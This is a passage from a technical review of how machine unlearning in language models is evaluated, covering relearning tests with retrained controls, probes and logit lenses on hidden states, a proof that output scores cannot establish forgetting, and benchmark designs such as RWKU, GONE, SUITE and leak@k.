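The objection is decisive against any test that trains on the whole forget set and reports only the final score. It therefore weakens the results in the first three rows of the table of outcomes, where the relearned models had just been trained on the test material. The objection is weaker when the tester holds out part of the forget set, though the other forgotten facts may still contain clues. It barely applies to the TOFU experiment with similarly worded questions, or to GradDiff's recovery after training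 on unrelated facts, since neither training set contained the answers.

A retrained model provides a control for all three designs. The tester gives it exactly the same further training as the unlearned model and compares the scores:

$$\text{evidence of surviving knowledge} = E_{\text{unlearned, then trained}} - E_{\text{retrained, then trained}}$$

If the unlearned and retrained models both reach 80 per cent, the further training can account for the whole score. If the unlearned model reaches 80 per cent and the retrained one 10, most of the unlearned model's correct answers came from what it had retained. Even training on the whole forget set would be informative if the two models were compared after each step, because a model that retains a fact should relearn it faster than one that never had it. Comparison with the retrained model also accounts for guessing and for answers that follow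 from facts both models have learned.

Xu and colleagues define the goal of unlearning as a model retrained without the forgotten data, but they measure recovery against the original model. Yoon and colleagues say that further training on harmless data should not bring forgotten facts back in a retrained model, but their main comparison includes only unlearned models. Testing a retrained model too would take little compute on TOFU, because its facts are about invented authors and are taught through fine-tuning. For the facts that Singh and colleagues used, it would require pretraining Llama again.

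### The questions left out after relearning

None of the relearning experiments described here tests composed questions, or reverse questions in a direction that unlearning didn't cover. The TOFU questions give a description and ask for a name, but the model unlearned them in that same direction. Qian and colleagues ask composed questions after sampling and quantization, but not after further training.

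Suppose a model has unlearned only the direct question about Camila Flores's child, and training on other families makes it name Wyatt again. If a tester had also asked the reverse question before that training, about who Wyatt's mother is, they would know whether the model had kept that answer. If it had lost both answers and only the direct one returned, the further training would have undone the suppression in one direction. Composed questions could show whether the model can use a returned fact or only repeat it. Testers would need to ask the retrained control these questions too, because general training may improve a model's ability to combine facts regardless of what it has forgotten.

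## Traces of a forgotten fact inside the model

A relearning test changes the model, but someone who has the weights can also inspect the internal states it computes while reading a question, without changing it. If the states for "Camila Flores's child" still identify Wyatt Ross, the information may have survived even though the model no longer outputs his name.

### Three ways of looking inside

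A probe is a small classifier that takes internal states as its input. *LUMOS* (2026) describes a typical procedure:

1. Pair each question with one correct and one incorrect answer, such as "Wyatt Ross" and some other name.
2. Run the model on each pair and record its state at the last token, in every layer.
3. For each layer, fit a classifier that predicts from the state whether the answer is correct.
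4. Pick the layer whose classifier does best on a separate set of questions, and use that classifier on the test questions.

The classifier computes $p = \sigma(w \cdot h + b)$, where $h$ is the state, $w$ and $b$ are learned when the classifier is trained, and $\sigma$ converts the result to a number between 0 and 1. It is called a linear probe because it uses a weighted sum of the numbers in the state. A high $p$ for Wyatt and a low $p$ for other names would suggest that the model still distinguishes the right answer. The score in *LUMOS* is the average $p$ for correct answers only. The scores for wrong answers matter too, because a classifier that accepts every answer would also score well on the correct ones.

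Decoding from intermediate layers needs no labelled examples. A language model multiplies its final state by a matrix to get a score for every token. The logit lens applies the same matrix to the state of an earlier layer, as if the model stopped there. If "Wyatt" ranks high at layer 20 but low at the last layer, the layers in between have suppressed it. The method assumes that earlier layers represent words in the same way as the last one, and *Measure, Don't Optimize* (2026) points out that they may not. It therefore uses the Jacobian lens (also used in DUMIC), which first passes the state through a linear approximation of the remaining layers.

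The third approach is to give the original and unlearned models the same text and measure how far apart their internal states are. A large gap shows that unlearning changed how the model processes the text, and a small gap suggests that it changed little, but neither result identifies a particular fact.

### Early evidence that facts survive

Patil, Hase and Bansal (2023), in *Can Sensitive Information Be Deleted From LLMs?*, used the logit lens to look for deleted facts. They edited GPT-J, one fact at a time, to answer "dummy" instead of a fact it knew, and then collected 20 candidate answers from its intermediate layers. In one version, the candidates were the most probable tokens at several layers. In another, they were the tokens whose probability rose or fell most between neighbouring layers, since a suppressed answer should appear and then disappear.

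With ROME, a method that edits a single layer, the deleted answer was among the 20 candidates for up to 38 per cent of 587 facts. With MEMIT, which edits several layers, it was among them for up to 89 per cent of 454 facts from another dataset. When the answer is a country such as Spain, 20 candidates could include it by chance, and the main results include no comparison with facts that GPT-J never knew. But a single candidate was enough 18 per cent of the time, which is harder to explain by chance.

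In *Eight Methods to Evaluate Robust Unlearning in LLMs*, Lynch, Guo and colleagues (2024) studied the unlearned model from the Who's Harry Potter paper. GPT-4 scored the model's familiarity with the books from its writing, and the score was 77 per cent lower than the original Llama-2's. The team also trained linear probes on trivia questions with two possible answers. When the wrong answer was easy to dismiss, the probes were as accurate on the unlearned model as on the original. When the wrong answer was more plausible, the probes were slightly less accurate on the unlearned model.

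This is weak evidence of hidden knowledge, because the unlearned model could still answer the trivia questions when asked. It did almost as well as the original model on two-choice questions and better on short written answers. The probes may also have learned a shortcut. The wrong answers in the easy questions were less closely related to Harry Potter, so a probe could score well by preferring whichever answer sounded more like the books. This could explain why the probes beat the original model's own answers, which Lynch and colleagues read as a sign that models hold knowledge they fail to express. Probes fitted without labels also matched on the easy questions, though their accuracy varied a good deal from layer to layer.

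Hong, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Intrinsic Test of Unlearning Using Parametric Knowledge Traces*, looked at the weights themselves. Each layer of a language model has a part called the MLP, whose output is a weighted sum:

$$o = \sum_j m_j v_j$$

The vectors $v_j$ are weights, so they stay the same for every input, while the activations $m_j$ depend on the input. Multiplying a vector by the output matrix shows which tokens it makes more probable. For one vector, these include "Harry", "Hog", "Herm" and "wand".

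Hong and colleagues built the ConceptVectors benchmark by having GPT-4 rate how clearly each vector's top tokens expressed a concept, then choosing the clearest by hand. They then added random noise to each chosen vector and kept the vector only if the noise substantially changed the model's answers about that concept and left answers about other concepts much the same. This left 285 vectors, 105 in Llama-2-7B-chat and 180 in OLMo-7B.

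The table gives results for Llama. Token overlap compares a vector's top 200 tokens before and after unlearning. The other columns use BLEU, which measures how closely an answer's wording matches the model's answer before unlearning. All scores run from 0 to 1. Needle damages only the concept vector.

| Method | Token overlap | Answers about the concept | Answers about other concepts |
|---|---|---|---|
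| Gradient ascent | 0.988 | 0.119 | 0.169 |
| NPO | 0.985 | 0.186 | 0.262 |
| RMU | 0.999 | 0.157 | 0.204 |
| MEMIT (maximum entropy) | 0.813 | 0.036 | 0.349 |
| Needle | 0.058 | 0.532 | 0.947 |

Gradient ascent, NPO and RMU drastically changed the model's answers but barely changed the vectors. Hong and colleagues conclude that these methods suppress knowledge without erasing it. However, the methods changed answers about other concepts nearly as much, so general disruption accounts for much of their effect.

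Needle shows that the original model relied on these vectors, although Hong and colleagues had selected them for this effect. Needle also left the concept's score at 0.532, so other weights must hold part of the knowledge. *Precise In-Parameter Concept Erasure in Large Language Models* (Gur-Arieh, Suslik and colleagues, 2025) pursues the idea of erasing concepts directly in the weights.

ConceptVectors covers only concepts with a clear vector of their own, and only the MLP layers. Hong and colleagues acknowledge that models may store rarer knowledge more subtly. A family that appears in a few hundred fine-tuning examples may have no such vector. Even if it did, a vector that promotes both "Camila" and "Wyatt" would not show that one is the other's mother.

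### What a probe can learn by itself

Later studies mostly agree that unlearned models retain more information than their answers reveal. *On the Recoverability of Private Information Unlearning in Large Language Models* (2026) examined the final token scores instead of the hidden layers. In one test, restricting the model's output to tokens that suited the type of attribute recovered 97 per cent of the apparently forgotten postcodes. The test itself involved no training, and guessing would not achieve that rate, so the model must have kept the postcodes.

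*Do LLMs Really Forget? Hidden-State Leakage in Model Unlearning and How to Fix It* (2026, not the paper by Wei and colleagues with the same main title) trains a decoder for each layer to write out answers from the hidden states, using part of the forget set for training and the rest for testing. On TOFU, MUSE and WMDP, it finds that the information stays in the hidden states and that unlearning mainly makes the model's output stage insensitive to it. Holding out part of the forget set prevents the decoder from memorising the tested answers, but the two parts may still share information. For example, if questions about one TOFU author are in both parts, the decoder could learn the author's name or genre in training and reuse it in the test.

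The best control is to train the same probe on a retrained model. The clearest results come from image classifiers. In *An Illusion of Unlearning?*, Gao, Unal and colleagues (2026) made classifiers forget whole classes of image, then trained linear probes on the last hidden layer to recognise all the classes. The table shows the probes' accuracy on the forgotten classes, in per cent. CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and Tiny-ImageNet are standard image collections. NegGrad+ combines gradient ascent with training on the retain set. The last column shows results for networks trained with random labels for the forgotten classes.

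| Forgotten classes | Original | Retrained | NegGrad+ | SCRUB | Random labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 1 class | 94.0 | 77.4 | 67.1 | 74.8 | 92.5 |
| CIFAR-100, 1 class | 75.0 | 85.2 | 67.2 | 72.4 | 79.0 |
| CIFAR-100, 10 classes | 75.9 | 60.9 | 62.3 | 66.9 | 72.1 |
| Tiny-ImageNet, 20 classes | 66.1 | 30.4 | 54.7 | 56.9 | 57.8 |

The retrained networks were trained without the missing classes and never predicted them, yet a probe still identified the missing CIFAR-10 class 77 per cent of the time. The probe succeeded because it was trained on labelled examples of the class, and because features a network learns for some animals also help to identify others. For one CIFAR-100 class, the probe was more accurate on the retrained network than on any of the unlearned ones, so high probe accuracy there is not evidence of leftover knowledge.

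The probes' accuracy gap above the retrained network is a better measure than their closeness to the original accuracy, which Gao and colleagues emphasise. The gap strongly supports their case for 20 Tiny-ImageNet classes, where every unlearned network in the table is at least 24 percentage points above the retrained one. For the single CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 classes, NegGrad+ and SCRUB score no higher than the retrained network.

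A fact like Wyatt's name is less affected by this problem, because general features do not reveal who someone's child is. A probe can still learn the name if its training data include it, even in another wording. *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-tuning of Language Models* (2026) avoids this in experiments on sequences that follow artificial rules. It trains the probe only on rules the model was supposed to keep and tests it on deleted ones. In the family example, the probe would train on other mothers and their children. A high score would then be convincing evidence that the model still represents the deleted facts, but a low score could just mean that it represents them differently from the kept ones.

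### Why output scores cannot prove forgetting

The studies above found traces behind particular outputs. *Forgetting by Rewriting* (Bhattacharjee, Farazi and colleagues, 2026) proves more generally that no score based on a network's outputs can establish that information is gone.

1. An output score, such as accuracy on the forget set, depends only on the outputs that the network gives for each input.
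2. Two networks with the same outputs for every input therefore always get the same score.
3. Take a network $g$ with a perfect score, which could even be a retrained one, and the original network $f$.
4. Build a wider network whose last hidden layer contains the features of both, $h_g$ and $h_f$, and give the features of $f$ zero weight in the output:

$$\tilde{g}(x) = V_g\,h_g(x) + 0 \cdot h_f(x) + b_g = g(x)$$

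5. The wider network has the same outputs as $g$, so it also gets a perfect score.
6. A linear probe on its last hidden layer can recover anything it could have recovered from $f$.
7. A perfect output score is therefore compatible with the survival of all the original information, and cannot prove that any of it has gone.

The proof applies to networks whose outputs are a weighted sum of the features in the last hidden layer. It also assumes that the tester cannot rule out the wider network. A tester who knows the exact architecture could rule out the extra features, and in some simple models with known features, the outputs determine everything. Classifiers provide an example without extra features. Deleting the output for one class reduces accuracy on that class to zero but leaves every hidden layer unchanged.

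Bhattacharjee and colleagues ran their experiments only on image networks. Language models also use a matrix to compute token scores from the last hidden state, so a similar construction should be possible for them. But it would show only that such a model can exist, not that NPO or gradient ascent produces one.

If $g$ is a retrained network, the wider network answers every question exactly as the retrained one would, so no paraphrase, reverse question or composed question could reveal the fact. Only someone with access to the hidden states or weights, or able to train the model further, could recover it. The hidden copy may not matter much for a company that only lets customers ask questions, but it does matter for one that publishes its weights.

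Bhattacharjee and colleagues propose comparing the unlearned network with several networks trained without the forgotten data, using the same probes on every layer instead of relying on output scores. The ProbeGap is the difference between the unlearned network's probe results and the retrained average. They tested 14 methods of making a small image network forget the digit 3. Almost all reduced accuracy on that digit to 0.6 per cent or less, but no approximate method fell within the retrained range on every probe. Some unlearned networks kept more information than the retrained ones, and others kept less.

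Bhattacharjee and colleagues' experiments with backdoors again show how much a probe can learn by itself. A backdoor makes a network give an attacker's chosen output when the input contains a hidden pattern, or trigger. After an edit had apparently removed three kinds of trigger, the researchers trained a new output layer on the features from just before the edited point in the network. With the new layers, the triggers worked 94, 100 and 73 per cent of the time. On networks that had never learned the triggers, the same procedure gave 1.5, 58 and 2.4 per cent. For the second trigger, more than half of the apparent recovery could therefore have come from training the new layer.

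### Information the model does not use

Even if a retrained control shows that the probe didn't learn the fact itself, the model may not use what the probe finds. The wider network in the proof is an extreme case: a probe can decode everything in $h_f$, but none of it affects the output. *What do your logits know?* (2026) reviews many findings that hidden states contain more than the next-token predictions reveal, and examines how much of this extra information reaches the scores behind the model's choices. The full title of *Do Hidden States Know More Than the Model Says?* (2026) gives the answer "Mostly Not".

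To find out whether a model uses some information, researchers alter the part that seems to hold it and check whether the answers change. Hong and colleagues did this by adding noise to concept vectors in the original model. Their result shows that the original model used the vectors, but not whether the unlearned model still does. The test is harder to apply after unlearning, because a model that has stopped naming Wyatt no longer gives the answer that the noise would disrupt.

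They therefore also measured how strongly the vectors were active while Llama read questions about ten concepts. The average activation was 2.50 in the original model, 2.14 after gradient ascent with retain training, and 1.42 after DPO. One type of adversarial prompt raised the activations in the two unlearned models to 3.51 and 2.92, so the vectors can still be activated. But the same prompts raised the original model's activation to 4.02, so much of the rise is not specific to unlearned models.

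Whether unused information counts as a failure depends on the standard. If a probe recovers Wyatt's name and cannot have learned it elsewhere, the model fails the standard of no recoverable information, even if it never uses the name. Under the retraining standard, it fails only if the same probe recovers less from a retrained model.

### When a probe finds nothing

A model can still hold information that a probe fails to detect. Patil and colleagues edited GPT-J to defeat the logit lens by spreading the probabilities at each layer over many tokens. This cut the success rate of their best logit-lens test from 38 to 2.4 per cent. But when they asked the model reworded questions, the deleted fact still appeared among 20 answers in 28 per cent of cases.

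Bhattacharjee and colleagues found something similar within a single network. They edited one layer so that a linear probe could hardly distinguish the forgotten class from the others, scoring 0.014 on a scale from 0 to 1. At the next layer, the score was 0.46. The edited layer must have kept information in a form that a linear probe could not read, and the next layer made it readable again.

Before trusting a negative result, a tester should check that the same probe succeeds on the original model. If it fails there too, its failure on the unlearned model is not evidence of forgetting. Testing every layer and using more than one kind of probe make a negative result more convincing, but the result still covers only the layers and probes tested.

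### How far the states have moved

Comparing a model's internal states before and after unlearning doesn't require choosing a probe. Xu and colleagues used four measures to compare the model before and after. PCA similarity compares the direction in which a layer's states vary most before unlearning with the direction afterward. PCA shift measures how far the states move in the plane of the original model's two main directions, and its average over all layers is the mean PCA distance. Centered kernel alignment (CKA) measures whether texts that produced similar states before unlearning still do, and a value of 1 means the pattern of similarities is unchanged. Fisher information measures how sensitive the model's predictions are to small changes in its weights.

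The table shows the results of using gradient ascent on Yi-6B for a hundred unlearning requests, with three learning rates (the size of each training step). A model counts as recovered if further training on the forget set restored its accuracy.

| Learning rate | Forget-set accuracy after unlearning | Distance, forget set | Distance, retain set | Recovered? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.000003 | 16.8% | 9.6 | 6.9 | yes |
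| 0.000005 | 9.1% | 11.5 | 8.8 | yes |
| 0.00003 | 0.05% | 133.2 | 121.5 | no |

All three models had lost most of their accuracy, but the distances separated the two recoverable models from the permanently damaged one before any further training. The measure is therefore useful for detecting permanent damage, but less useful for detecting the loss of particular information, because the states for the retain set moved almost as far as those for the forget set.

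The distance also doesn't predict recovery by itself. The WAGLE model regained little of its accuracy, yet its distance of 11.8 was almost the same as that of a model that recovered fully (11.5). Their recovery probably differed because the WAGLE model was trained further on retain-set text and the other model on the forget set. Xu and colleagues limit their claim about prediction to comparisons with a fixed amount and source of training data.

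After a single unlearning request, PCA similarity and CKA stayed close to 1, which Xu and colleagues take as a sign that the forgetting was superficial. But a model retrained without a small forget set might also have states close to the original's, so these values should be compared with those of a retrained model. The PCA distance also uses only two directions per layer, while one person's name could be encoded in any of the many minor directions. Xiao and colleagues found that unlearning changes little in those minor directions.

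### Reading a fact in both directions

None of these studies compares internal evidence for the forward and reverse forms of an unlearned fact. Coda-Forno and colleagues come closest. They found that the two forms produce distant states, but they studied facts that models had learned rather than unlearned. Calderon and colleagues showed that models can recognise reverse answers they fail to recall, but their evidence comes from outputs, not internal states.

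The gap matters because a probe reads the states that a single prompt produces. If a model stores the two directions of a fact separately, a probe on "Camila Flores's child is" could miss Wyatt while one on "Wyatt Ross's mother is" still finds Camila. Running both probes on the original, unlearned and retrained models would show whether unlearning had weakened one direction more than the other. Concept vectors couldn't show this, because a vector that promotes both names doesn't indicate which name the model can retrieve from the other.

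## Designing questions that cover a fact's relations

Probing a model's internal states requires access to its weights, but most users can only ask the model questions. Whether it seems to have forgotten Camila Flores's child depends on what they ask. Several research groups have proposed ways to build question sets from the relations around a fact, rather than from whatever the tester happens to think of. Their designs differ in where the relations come from, which questions they include, what the model should still know and how they score the answers.

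### Where the relations come from

An outside database is the tidiest source. Dahal and colleagues drew the facts in GONE from Wikidata and ConceptNet, a collection of everyday relations such as what an object is used for. ConceptNet's relations often have several right answers, so the researchers used them only for simpler tests. A database lists facts independently of the model, but the list may not match what a model has learned, and it won't cover someone as obscure as Camila Flores.

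Other designs start from text. *RWKU* (Jin, Cao and colleagues, 2024) uses GPT-4 to write questions from the Wikipedia pages of 200 famous people, chosen by page views. *From Chaos to Clarity* (Jiang, Zhai and colleagues, 2026) starts from the text that the model is meant to forget. Its system, LUCID, uses an extraction model to turn that text into triples, then a language model to write roughly four questions for each triple.

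Jiang and colleagues applied LUCID to MUSE's news articles and Harry Potter books, and found that MUSE's own 100 questions cover little of this material. They counted a fact as covered if its two entities appeared in MUSE's questions, whatever the relation. Even so, the questions covered only 0.78 per cent of the 24,763 facts from the news articles to be forgotten, and 7.1 per cent of the 41,123 from the books. The totals are rough because the extraction makes many mistakes. In samples the researchers checked by hand, 76 per cent of the news triples and 61 per cent of the book triples were accurate.

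A language model can also supply the list of facts. For SUITE, Peleg and colleagues had Gemini 3 Pro name 25 facts on each topic, then checked them with ChatGPT and by hand. Shah and colleagues instead prompt the model under test for the facts. Wang and colleagues combine text and model by extracting a graph of facts from text, filling in missing relations, and keeping only the facts for which the model's confidence is high enough.

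### Building a graph from the model's own answers

Shah and colleagues' procedure runs before unlearning, when the model has no reason to withhold anything. For Stephen King it works like this:

1. A prompt generates questions about ten aspects of King, including his links to other people and things, lesser-known facts and controversies. The model answers them, and a language model breaks the answers into triples such as (Stephen King, wrote, *The Shining*).
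2. The procedure repeats this for each entity it has just found, so *The Shining* leads to Jack Torrance. It finishes one level of entities before it starts on the next.
3. The model rates from 0 to 10 how relevant each triple is to King, and the procedure discards generic entities such as "books". It also asks the model whether pairs of names, such as Stephen King and Stephen Edwin King, mean the same person, and merges them if so.

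A path through the graph that leads to King then becomes a composed question, and the merged names supply aliases.

Without a limit, the number of entities would multiply at every level. The procedure therefore shrinks each level by a factor $\alpha$. If the first level has $b_0$ entities, $d$ further levels bring the total to

$$N = b_0\,\frac{1-\alpha^{d+1}}{1-\alpha}$$

With $\alpha$ at 0.8, the graphs for the people in RWKU averaged 57.6 entities after one level, 103.7 after two and 140.5 after three. Each level adds four-fifths as many entities as the one before, so the average can't pass 288 however deep the search goes.

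Each entity requires at least three model calls: one to elicit facts, one to extract triples and one to check for aliases. With further alias checks and retries, the total came to between 228 and 1,942 calls per starting entity. Covering all 200 people in RWKU would take between about 46,000 and 388,000 calls. Testers can reuse a graph for every unlearning method they apply to the same model, but they need a new graph for a different model.

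To see what the graphs miss, Shah and colleagues compared them with two existing benchmarks. They found a matching triple for 10,256 of RWKU's 13,131 questions (78 per cent) and for 2,636 of TOFU's 4,000 (66 per cent). These figures slightly overstate coverage, because a graph that lists only one of an author's books counts as covering a question about which books the author has written. The comparison also can't detect facts that the model knows but both the graph and the benchmark omit.

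The new questions and RWKU rank unlearning methods similarly, with a rank correlation of 0.87 on forgetting. So the graph may not matter much to someone who only wants to choose a method, but it matters more if they need to know how much information is left.

### Which questions, about which facts

RWKU has an unusually wide range of question forms. Its questions about the people a model should forget include 3,268 fill-in-the-blank sentences, 2,879 ordinary questions and 6,984 questions in nine forms meant to draw out a suppressed answer. The nine forms include reverse questions, aliases, multiple choice, other languages and added hints, but not composed questions.

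Testing several forms of question is useful because a method can do well on one form and fail on another. Jin and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct to refuse questions about each person. Its ROUGE score on ordinary questions fell from 76.4 to 13.4, while its score on fill-in-the-blank sentences fell only from 85.9 to 72.7.

Peleg and colleagues object that RWKU's reverse and alias questions are not tied to specific facts, so a tester can't follow one fact through its different forms. GONE and SUITE make this tracking possible. GONE's design gives each fact one direct question, two paraphrases, one reverse question and three composed ones, each in both question and fill-in-the-blank format. SUITE's direct, reverse and indirect questions each come in 15 wordings. FaithUn also includes composed questions, but Qian and colleagues class them all as one logical type, whereas their own benchmark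 has six.

Many questions in a benchmark can test the same fact. Hu, Kale and colleagues (2025), who built the BLUR benchmark partly from RWKU, found many duplicates and rewordings among RWKU's ordinary questions. They removed these and kept at most ten questions per person, which left 1,702 questions.

Designers also must decide whether to include facts that the model may never have known. Jin and colleagues kept only questions that Llama-3-8B could answer, but that filter doesn't carry over to other models. Before any unlearning, Phi-3 Mini scored 51.8 on the same questions, compared with 79.6 for Llama. Shah and colleagues and Dahal and colleagues avoid this problem by checking the same models they later test.

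LUCID has no such filter, which makes its main result hard to interpret. On the news articles, its questions revealed 4,688 memorised answers in the model before unlearning, while MUSE's revealed 33. Jiang and colleagues present this as a 142-fold improvement in detection, but LUCID used 69,609 questions and MUSE used 100. About 7 per cent of LUCID's questions revealed a memorised answer, compared with 33 per cent of MUSE's. After unlearning with task vectors, LUCID's questions revealed 4,853 memorised answers, slightly more than before. If the model couldn't give most of the answers before unlearning, a count of the ones it gives afterwards is a poor measure of forgetting.

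Filtering also removes reverse questions that the model fails before unlearning, which leaves the facts it recalls most easily in both directions. The results may not hold for facts it knows less well. Testers can instead keep all the questions and compare each model's score with its own earlier score, as Qian and colleagues do.

### What the unlearning data may include

If the unlearning data contain the test questions, a low score may only mean that the model has learned not to answer those questions. Dahal and colleagues therefore allow only direct questions in training. Peleg and colleagues allow direct and reverse questions but hold back indirect ones. They also had Claude Sonnet 4.6 write the training wordings and Gemini 3 Pro write the test wordings, so that a method can't succeed by picking up one model's style. Since SUITE's training data include reverse questions, the reverse score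 of a model trained on them shows whether forgetting extends to new wordings, but not whether it extends to a new form of question.

RWKU is stricter, giving the developer only the person's name, with no forget set or retain set. This resembles a real deletion request, because a person can't point to every document that mentions them. Jin and colleagues have the original model write about the person, then train it on that text. With gradient ascent on Llama, the model's text worked about as well as the person's Wikipedia page, leaving scores of 41.9 and 41.4 respectively on the forgotten people. It also did less harm to neighbouring facts, where the score fell from 90.7 to 79.0 with the model's text and to 68.1 with the Wikipedia page.

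### Where forgetting should stop

A question set also has to check that the model keeps the facts it should, and the difficult cases are facts close to the target. Jin and colleagues give the example of a model that has unlearned Stephen King. It should no longer be able to name the author of *The Shining*, but it should still be able to name the actor who plays Jack Torrance in the film. Their 11,379 questions about neighbouring facts concern entities linked from each person's Wikipedia page. These questions measure damage near the target, but they don't distinguish close neighbours from distant ones.

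SUITE sorts them into 16 tiers, numbered from 0 to 15. For the Challenger disaster, tier 0 covers other facts about the shuttle, such as the year of its first flight. Further out come the shuttle Columbia and its own disaster, and after those other accidents and space missions. Tiers 11 to 15 appear only in the test. Three more groups check for other kinds of damage:

- questions that share a form with the forgotten ones, such as how many seconds Usain Bolt took to finish the 100 metres
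- questions that share a word, such as the depth of the Challenger Deep
- unrelated general knowledge

Scoring each tier separately shows damage that a single average would hide. Before unlearning, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct answered 44 per cent of the tier 0 questions and 47.6 per cent of those in tiers 6 to 15. After training on direct questions alone, RMU still scored 44.8 per cent on the distant tiers but 0 on tier 0, and none of the six methods scored above 16 per cent on tier 0. Tier 0 scores were considerably higher after training on SUITE's own data, which includes some tier 0 questions. They ranged from 17 to 39 per cent, depending on the method, after the model had unlearned all four topics in turn.

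GONE uses a distance rule instead. If the target fact is $(h, r, t)$, a retained fact has the same subject $h$ but a different relation and object, $(h, r', t')$. The two objects must be more than three steps apart in the knowledge graph:

$$d(t, t') > 3$$

The relation must also come from a different family. For example, after a model unlearns that Einstein won the Nobel Prize, a tester may ask where he was born but not about other relations involving awards. This rule is meant to prevent anyone from inferring the forgotten fact from a retained one.

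The distance depends on which links count. Einstein connects the Nobel Prize to Germany in two steps, so the search has to ignore paths through the subject. Even then, a three-step path remains if the search follows relations in either direction, because the prize is awarded in Sweden, and Sweden and Germany both belong to the European Union.

The rule also leaves out the facts that people are most likely to disagree about. Suppose the target is that Wyatt Ross is Camila Flores's child. Camila's husband, Xavier Ross, is one step from Wyatt because he is Wyatt's father, so the test can't include a question about her marriage. Her birthplace qualifies only if it has no close link to Wyatt. A method could therefore erase the model's knowledge of Camila's marriage without losing any points. Leaving the marriage out does avoid having to decide whether the model should keep it, since someone could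 use it to deduce the target.

Shah and colleagues use the ratings of the model under test to decide which facts belong with the target. Peleg and colleagues criticise this because a wrong rating misclassifies a fact, and the tester would then penalise the model for keeping a fact it should keep or losing one it should lose.

Hu and colleagues argue that many real questions don't fit clearly into either what a model should forget or what it should still know. If a model has unlearned material on biological weapons, it is unclear how it should respond when someone asks whether Botox, a form of botulinum toxin, is a suitable treatment for migraines. BLUR tests a simpler kind of overlap by putting two questions in one prompt. One prompt asks what Harry Potter sees in the Mirror of Erised, which the model should have forgotten, and then asks for the name of a kingdom in *His Dark Materials*,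 which it should know.

Asking a forgotten question before a retained one lowered scores on the retained one. On the Harry Potter material, the NPO model's answers to the retained questions scored 0.302 by ROUGE when those questions were asked alone and 0.151 when they followed a forgotten one. On RWKU, the score fell from 0.191 to 0.053. Some of this drop may be unrelated to unlearning. The score compares each answer with the original model's answer to the retained question alone, and Hu and colleagues don't report how the original model scores on the combined prompts. In one of their examples, the original model's statement of Euler's theorem is quite different when the question is the second of two.

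Their other test is cleaner. They replaced wrong options in four-option general-knowledge questions with terms from the forgotten material, which leaves the right answer unchanged. After unlearning on WMDP, RMU's accuracy fell from 61.0 to 49.7 per cent, while gradient ascent and NPO were hardly affected. This is consistent with RMU's results in SUITE, where it produced gibberish whenever the word "Challenger" appeared.

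The same fact can also appear in both the text to be forgotten and the text to be retained. Jiang and colleagues extracted triples from MUSE's forget and retain sets and looked for exact matches. They found that 31.7 per cent of the facts in the forget set were also in the retain set for the news articles, and 33.7 per cent for the books. The overlap was greatest for MUSE's questions on the novels, which involved 2,922 facts, of which only 473 were missing from the retain set. This may partly explain why a model retrained without the novels could still answer some of the questions about them.

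Removing the overlap changes the results substantially. After unlearning with task vectors, the news model gave memorised answers to 14 per cent of all the questions LUCID generated, but to only 7 per cent of those about facts unique to the forget set. For the questions that Jiang and colleagues removed, the figure works out at about 24 per cent. In these results, overlap makes unlearning look less effective than it is because it adds correct answers, although Jiang and colleagues write that it makes tests overestimate unlearning. Exact matching will also miss shared facts that are worded differently in the two sets, and mistakes in extraction could create some false matches.

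### Scoring the same answers in different ways

Imagine ten target facts, each with a direct, a paraphrased, a reverse and a composed question, and a tester who accepts a score of up to 10 per cent after unlearning. The model gives these numbers of correct answers:

| | Direct | Paraphrased | Reverse | Composed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 10 | 9 | 4 | 7 | 30 of 40 |
| After unlearning | 0 | 0 | 3 | 1 | 4 of 40 |

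The model averages 10 per cent over all questions and passes. It has kept 4 of the 30 answers it originally got right, or 13 per cent, and narrowly fails on that measure. On reverse questions, it has kept three of four. A worst-case rule counts a fact as revealed if any question elicits it. If the four remaining answers concern four different facts, this rule gives 40 per cent.

Averages are easy to compare but can hide a serious weakness. In RWKU, the refusal-trained Llama scored 33.1 overall but 72.7 on fill-in-the-blank sentences. Shah and colleagues average accuracy over questions of one, two and three hops, then combine this with accuracy on retained facts. Their best method, ULD, has a combined score of 80.2 out of 100, although the model still answers 28 per cent of the three-hop questions.

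Scores based on change can use either subtraction or a ratio. Dahal and colleagues average ROUGE over related questions and subtract the score before unlearning from the score after. Qian and colleagues divide one by the other. The choice can change which of two drops looks larger. In GONE, NPO lowered Llama's ROUGE score on direct questions by 0.56, about three-fifths of its original value, and Mistral's score on composed questions by 0.42, almost all of its original value. A ratio seems to be the better measure of how much was removed, though it becomes unstable when the original score is close to zero.

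SUITE scores retention by the average and forgetting by the worst case, so a fact counts as forgotten only if none of its 45 prompts (three questions in 15 wordings each) reveals it. Worst-case scoring catches facts that one type of question alone would miss. After Llama had unlearned all four topics with PDU, direct and indirect questions revealed 20 of the 100 facts and reverse questions revealed 18. Together they revealed 33, since only five facts appeared in both groups.

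All these rules usually take one answer to each question. Reisizadeh, Ruan and colleagues (2025), in *Leak@k*, score the most revealing of $k$ sampled answers. If $S_j$ is the score of answer $j$, then

$$\text{leak@}k = \mathbb{E}\Big[\max_{1 \le j \le k} S_j\Big]$$

When each answer is simply right or wrong, this is the chance of at least one right answer in $k$ tries. Drawing only $k$ answers would give a noisy estimate, so they draw $n = 200$ and count the number $c$ that are right. The estimate is then

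$$1 - \binom{n-c}{k} \Big/ \binom{n}{k}$$

In the example above, suppose 4 of 200 sampled answers to a direct question name the right person. The estimated chance of getting at least one correct answer is 2 per cent in one try and 79 per cent in 64 tries.

Lucky guesses add up in the same way. Reisizadeh and colleagues tested Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct on TOFU and used a second model to check whether each response implied the correct answer.

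| Model | 1 answer | 8 answers | 128 answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.288 | 0.635 | 0.886 |
| NPO | 0.206 | 0.476 | 0.745 |
| Retrained without the forget set | 0.169 | 0.380 | 0.622 |

NPO reaches 0.745, but a model with no training on these authors reaches 0.622, so only the difference of 0.123 suggests surviving knowledge. An example from MUSE shows how a model can answer correctly without having learned the fact. The question asks which bus route will replace the 666 to Hel, in Poland, and the answer is 669. The retrained model gave that number in at least one of 64 tries, and the number isn't hard to guess.

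Leakage also depends on the sampling settings. In these tests, sampling more answers hardly increased leakage when the model could draw only on the most probable tokens that together made up 20 per cent of the probability, but increased it sharply when the model could draw on all tokens. Reports of leak@k therefore need to include the sampling settings and a retrained model's score.

The table compares the proposals on each choice.

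| Proposal | Relations come from | Questions about the target | Only facts known beforehand? | Kept out of training | Facts to keep | Score for forgetting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
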